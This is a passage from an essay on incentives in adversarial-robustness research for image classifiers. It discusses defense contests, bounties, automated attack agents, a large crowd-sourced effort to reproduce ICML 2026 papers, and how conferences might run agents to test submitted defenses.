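The contest had two phases and offered prizes only in the second. In the first, a warm-up, defenders only had to resist three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that rotates and shifts the picture. Brown and colleagues showed that this would prove little by building a worthless defense that stopped both pixel attacks. It adds random noise to the picture, which confuses the attack that searches along the boundary between the two classes. It then reports a score of exactly 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other, which hides the small changes that the other attack needs to measure. They planned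 to open the second phase only after researchers had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks, and set no date for it.

Carlini's 2024 offer of dinner for breaking the next defense at a security conference follows the same principle on a much smaller scale, since it rewards a correct break whether or not the technique is new. Companies also pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their products, but someone who breaks a published defense can collect one only if the company uses that defense and includes it in the program. Bounties may therefore draw skilled attackers towards commercial systems and away from untested academic defenses. They also don't produce a publication, which a student looking for an academic job needs more than a modest payment.

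### Automated attackers

Automation could make defenses so easy to break that the reward for breaking them matters less. AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks released in 2020, automated the routine part of testing. An AI agent could do more by reading a defense's paper, examining its code and writing an attack specific to it. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote the code for Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian, but Carlini directed the work.

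The largest recent trial of automated checking covered published claims in general, not defenses in particular. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to use their coding agents to check papers from ICML 2026. *Reproducing ICML 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives the dates as 15 July to 2 August and offers $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants, or at most $15,000 in total. Participants may also have spent their own money.

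Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reported these results:

| Result | Number or share |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,221 |
| Records of attempts | 6,816 |
| Papers examined | 2,226 |
| Claims extracted from the papers | 35,908 |
| Papers with at least one verified claim | 51% |
| Papers that agents fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| Papers with at least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
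| Papers on which independent teams got conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

In less than three weeks, volunteers made about three attempts per paper, which no conference could ask of its reviewers. But their results sometimes conflicted, so one agent's verdict is not enough. Teams could disagree only about papers that at least two of them had examined, so the rate of disagreement among those papers was probably higher than 11%. The automated judge that decided whether a claim had held up could also make mistakes. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of how many ICML papers are wrong.

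This kind of checking can give false reassurance about a defense. Suppose a paper claims 60% robust accuracy because it tested only a weak attack, and an adaptive attack would reduce the figure to zero. An agent that reruns the paper's code gets 60% and marks the claim as verified. To find the mistake, the agent has to try to break the defense. The Hugging Face leaderboard displayed verified claims, which gave participants a visible reward for confirming a paper and apparently a smaller one for refuting it.

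Breaking a defense is in one respect easier to automate than reproducing a paper, because a simple program can check whether an attack worked. The program checks that no pixel in an altered picture differs from the original by more than the allowed amount. It then runs the original defense, not the agent's copy, on the picture and checks that the answer is wrong. If the defense uses randomness, the program repeats this second check several times. The pixel check would have caught the oversized changes in the attack on the multi-resolution defense.

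No such check exists for a failed attack. If an agent can't break a defense, the defense may be sound or the agent may not be good enough. Authors could exploit this, even unintentionally. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of breaking any unsound defense, independent of earlier attempts, and a researcher keeps adjusting an unsound idea until the agent fails. There is a 65% chance that this happens within ten versions. The researcher could then truthfully report that a strong automated attacker had failed to break the defense. Conferences could reduce this problem by running a different agent from the one available to authors, or by asking authors how many versions they tried.

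Breaks that take little effort could still change the incentives for defenders. In the invented example with 100 new defenses, authors who tested their work weakly published about twice as many papers as those who attacked it seriously, because reviewers caught only a third of the failures. Suppose a conference runs an agent on every submission, and the agent breaks 70% of the unsound defenses that reviewers would have missed. Authors with weak tests would then publish about 10.8 papers instead of 22, and careful authors would publish 10.6. The advantage of weak testing would almost disappear, even if the conference gave no more credit for negative results.

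Researchers who break published defenses would probably get less credit than they do now. Reviewers already object that a break with known tools contains nothing new, and the objection becomes stronger if anyone can get the same result from an agent for a few dollars. Many readers might come to feel about any break of a single defense the way Carlini felt about his third break of Sabre. Researchers could still earn credit for building a better agent, much as Croce and Hein did for AutoAttack, or for breaking a defense that had survived the agents, which would be more like breaking a respected cipher.
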